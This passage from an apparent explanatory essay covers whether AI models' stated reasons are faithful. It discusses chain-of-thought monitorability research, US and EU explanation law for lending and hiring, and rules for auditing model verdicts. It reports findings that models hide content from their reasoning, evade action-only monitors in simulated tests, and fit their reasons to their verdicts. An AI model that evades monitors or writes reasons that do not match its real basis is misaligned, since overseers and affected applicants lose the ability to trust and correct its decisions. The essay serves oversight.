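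Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told. In simulated tests, recent models were more likely than earlier models to evade monitors that had access only to their actions. Developers therefore can't assume that monitoring actions will make up for less informative reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

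*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared twelve models and found that the relationship between control over reasoning and monitorability depended on which kind of control the researchers measured and what the monitor was looking for. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that models can become harder to monitor even when researchers have trained them only to adopt apparently harmless personas, not to conceal anything.

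Davies and Bearman recommend publishing five measures and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra but still released the model. Google called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors but described its reasoning as still legible and informative.

### When the law requires reasons

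In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The lender can't just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's credit score was too low. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

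This requires explanations to be faithful, but only in a limited way. A lender has to disclose the main factors, but need not explain how each one counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a lender that refused a loan partly because of the age of the applicant's car must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. People and models asked to explain themselves tend instead to offer whatever cause sounds plausible. A model influenced by the car's age might well cite debt, and readers would find that letter more convincing.

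When a lender uses a scoring system, one way to find the reasons for a refusal, according to the commentary, is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. If they averaged 60 points for debt and 40 for income, and the applicant scored 25 and 35, debt is the main reason. A language model that reads a whole application and writes "refuse" provides no such points. A lender could instead have the model extract facts from the documents and use an ordinary formula to make the decision. The reasons would then come from the formula, though the lender would still have to check that the model had extracted the facts correctly.

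By contrast, Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Anyone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted, this right would apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so the original date alone isn't enough to tell whether someone can rely on the right today.

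An organization may be able to explain the system's role without quoting the model, for example by saying that the model ranked the applicants and a manager interviewed the top ten. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain, especially if the manager simply followed the ranking. An explanation the model wrote afterwards could be clear and meaningful to the applicant and still be wrong about why the model ranked them low.

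### Five working rules

People who rely on explanations should treat cited reasons as claims to test. The loan officer can compare them with the application. A lender that needs to know what caused a rejection can reduce only the debt in a copy of the application and see whether the model approves it. It should also make an irrelevant change to another copy, because Rastogi found that such changes can switch verdicts too.

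Testing refusals this way requires extra runs of the model. At the one or two dollars that Karvonen and colleagues spent investigating each behaviour, testing 100,000 refusals would cost $100,000 to $200,000, so a lender would probably test a sample. Fixing one fault may also not be enough to change the verdict, as with Rastogi's film profiles, so the lender may have to change several facts together.

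Organizations should also log the verdict and the reasons separately, and record which came first, the raw output, and the model's version and settings. Without the raw output, nobody can tell whether the model contradicted itself or a script parsed its output incorrectly.

Keeping such records takes storage and creates a privacy risk, because they may include details of an applicant's finances. Customers also may not have access to the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI showed customers only summaries, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. Davies and Bearman acknowledge legitimate reasons for this, including that competitors could train their own models on the text. Logging a summary arguably gives false assurance, because the summary may hide a contradiction. The log should at least identify it as a summary.

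When the verdict and reasons disagree, a person should review the case. The time this takes depends mostly on the number of false alarms. Suppose 300 of 10,000 judgments contain a real contradiction, and an automatic checker finds 80% of these but also flags 10% of the other 9,700 judgments. Reviewers then receive 240 real contradictions and 970 false alarms. At three minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 60 hours, and false alarms take up about four-fifths of that time.

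Reviewing judgments whose reasons contradict the verdict catches only a small share of the bad verdicts. When the judges studied by Mikhailov and colleagues disagreed with human preferences, their reasons hardly ever supported the human choice, so such a review would have missed nearly all of these cases. An organization should therefore also review a random sample of judgments whose reasons and verdict agree.

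Software should not silently choose between a model's verdict and its reasons when they contradict each other and nobody has reviewed the contradiction. In the loan example, suppose the model's reasons favour approval but its verdict is refusal. A program that regenerates the reasons until they support the refusal will produce a convincing letter to the applicant, and the bank will lose its only sign that something went wrong. Waiting for review delays the decision, which matters to someone who needs the money, and some systems have to answer immediately.

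On some tasks, it would be reasonable to have a fixed rule for whether to follow the verdict or the reasons when they disagree. In the logic exercise by Rao and colleagues, the written steps were right every time Claude's answer contradicted them, so always following the steps would have corrected every such error. This evidence from truth tables wouldn't justify the same rule for loans, but an organization with similar evidence for its own task can use a fixed rule, as long as it records each case in which the rule changed the verdict.

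The last rule is that developers should not train a model's reasons merely to match its verdicts. A model can earn a reward for agreement by basing its verdict on sound reasons, or by fitting its reasons to whatever verdict it was going to give. People do the latter after a swap in a choice blindness experiment. In a model, this would remove the contradictions without removing the errors behind them. Developers who follow this rule will have to accept more visible contradictions, which make a product look unreliable.

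Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, provide the best argument against extending this rule to all training on reasoning. They rewarded a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labelled examples of misconduct. They tried this on models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three cases, and the reasoning became more consistent with the output.

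A chain of thought that only stated the verdict would be very informative about the output but explain nothing. Bakker and Anwar report that the reasoning also became more relevant to the final answer, which is evidence that their models did more than state the verdict. Developers who try such training can check their own models by planting a mistake in the reasoning before and after training, as Cox and colleagues did. If the reasons agree with the verdict more often after training but the planted mistake changes fewer verdicts, the model has probably learned to fit its reasons to its verdicts.
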